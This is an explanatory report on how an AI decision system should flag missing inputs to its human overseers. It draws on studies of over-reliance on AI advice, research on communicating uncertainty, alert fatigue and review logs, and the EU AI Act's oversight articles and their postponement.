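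Some people were consistently more likely than others to follow faulty advice. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, these people's accuracy rose from 55% to 70% when they saw the advice only after making an initial choice. The other participants were about equally accurate either way, but faster when the advice came first. A system could in principle adapt to each overseer, but it would need a record of how they had responded to earlier advice.

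Time pressure can make people rely less on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe a study by Cao and colleagues in which participants made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the recommendation less. An overseer who has already decided may also ignore a flag that arrives just before the deadline, although the study did not test flags.

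These experiments are only indirect evidence about overseers. The participants were members of the public, all the information they needed was on the screen, and they could overrun the 60 seconds without penalty. Swaroop and colleagues did not test whether people respond well to a notice that something is missing.

More recent studies suggest that people can over-rely on AI even when they take longer over a decision. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer but also tended to defer to incorrect AI advice more often, although the evidence for this tendency was weak. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on its predictions, largely when they were wrong. This result was exploratory, and overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. The most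 persuasive explanations also made people respond much more slowly, even though timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared.

In *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, showing the AI's confidence level helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A confidence score is therefore better than no score, even though it cannot distinguish the three situations in the table above. These studies suggest that a flag should give the overseer facts to act on and leave out any argument for the system's recommendation.

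### Numbers or words

Designers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make overseers distrust the system. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern with members of the public. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third added that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

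The range made readers see the number as more uncertain but did not significantly reduce their trust in it. The verbal statement reduced trust by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Across all four online experiments, the average reduction in trust was 0.15 standard deviations for a range and 0.55 for an explicit verbal statement. Single words such as "estimated" had almost no effect on trust, but they also did not make readers see the number as more uncertain. A system that labels a figure "estimated" is therefore probably not alerting readers to its uncertainty.

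In a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 participants, readers considered the unemployment rate slightly more uncertain when the article included a range, but did not trust the figure significantly less. However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people expressed less trust in scientists after seeing a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range instead of a single number.

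In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, which did not significantly change how uncertain readers thought the figure was. They suggest readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide or narrow. An overseer could have the same difficulty with "chance of a fault: 10% to 70%". Adding "stop if above 50%" would make clear that, within that range, either stopping or continuing could be right.

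An overseer should trust a system's answer less if the system has only half its data, so preserving trust isn't always the right aim. A missing-data flag works well if trust falls when the answer is unreliable and stays high otherwise. The news experiments did not measure this, since readers had no decision to make and no time limit.

### How many flags to raise

People who receive too many unimportant alerts start to ignore them. This problem, known as alert fatigue, is familiar from hospital software that warns doctors about drug interactions. However, doctors who ignore most alerts are not necessarily making mistakes. Suppose they override 90 of 100 alerts, of which 85 were unimportant and 5 were important, and act correctly on the other 10. Most of the overrides were right, but the doctors still missed 5 of the 15 important alerts. A hospital needs to measure both the share of overrides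 that are right and the share of important alerts that doctors miss. Making alerts harder to override could simply force doctors to spend more time on unimportant ones.

Whether a system should flag every decision it makes with missing inputs, or only some of them, depends on how many the overseer can check. Suppose it makes 200 such decisions during a shift, 20 of which could be serious mistakes, and the overseer has time to examine 40. If the system flags all 200 in no particular order, the overseer will examine about four of the 20. If it flags only the 40 it ranks highest, and these include 16 of the 20, the overseer can examine all 16 but won't see the other four. If the 40 included only three of the 20, flagging all 200 would be better.

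The filter is most likely to fail where the system's model is wrong, and the recommendation fails with it because both depend on that model. Suppose the model does not include a type of bearing fault that shows up only in the vibration reading. The system will then calculate that the missing reading could not change the decision, hide the gap and report high confidence in its recommendation. An engineer who knew about this fault would have asked for the reading.

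Ranking the gaps without hiding any of them is usually better than either extreme. The overseer in the example could still examine the 40 highest-ranked cases, including the same 16, and look up any of the others. Vista similarly expanded the panels that seemed important and kept all the other data accessible. The people who know the equipment should also choose a few inputs whose status is always visible, whatever the model calculates. The system should interrupt the overseer only for gaps that could reverse an important decision and that the overseer has time to act on.

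### Logs for later review

Information that would distract an overseer before the deadline can still be useful afterwards. For each decision, the log should record the readings the system had, when each was taken and when it arrived, which inputs were missing, and how far the computation had progressed. It should also record the action, any flag, and the overseer's response. A reviewer needs to know exactly what was on the overseer's screen, because a mistake can look obvious to someone who has since seen the missing reading.

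The system should add late readings to the log when they arrive, so that overseers can check whether the missing data mattered. Suppose 600 decisions in one month lacked a vibration reading. In 500 cases the reading arrived later, and in 150 of those (30%) it would have reversed the decision, so a flag that puts the chance of reversal at 10% is badly wrong. The other 100 readings never arrived, so the rate for all 600 decisions could be anywhere from 25%, if none of those readings would have reversed the decision, to 42%, if all of them would have.

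Reviewers can also use logs to find gaps that a filter has hidden, but only if the logs include decisions without flags. If they examine a random sample of 100 unflagged gaps and find three that deserved a flag, a system with 10,000 such gaps has probably missed about 300.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for overseeing systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. They must also come with instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" (RGPD, *Article 13*).

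Article 14 concerns human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text. As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand its capabilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly
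- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it through a procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 does not mention missing inputs or unfinished computation. But an overseer probably can't interpret an output correctly without knowing that it lacks an important reading, so these duties seem to call for some kind of flag. The last duty also requires a suitable fallback action. The Act covers logs separately, in Article 12.

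None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them shortly before that date. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one of the reasons for changing the Act. The new dates depend on the kind of system:

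| High-risk systems | Articles 13 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |

The National Law Review describes the two groups, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* lists both dates.

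The duty concerning automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act places too much of the responsibility on the companies that provide AI systems and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. It also predicts that the duty will be hard to enforce. Even an overseer who understands automation bias may have only three seconds to read a flag. Article 14 sets no minimum response time, although a system that regularly raised its flags too late would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for effective human oversight.
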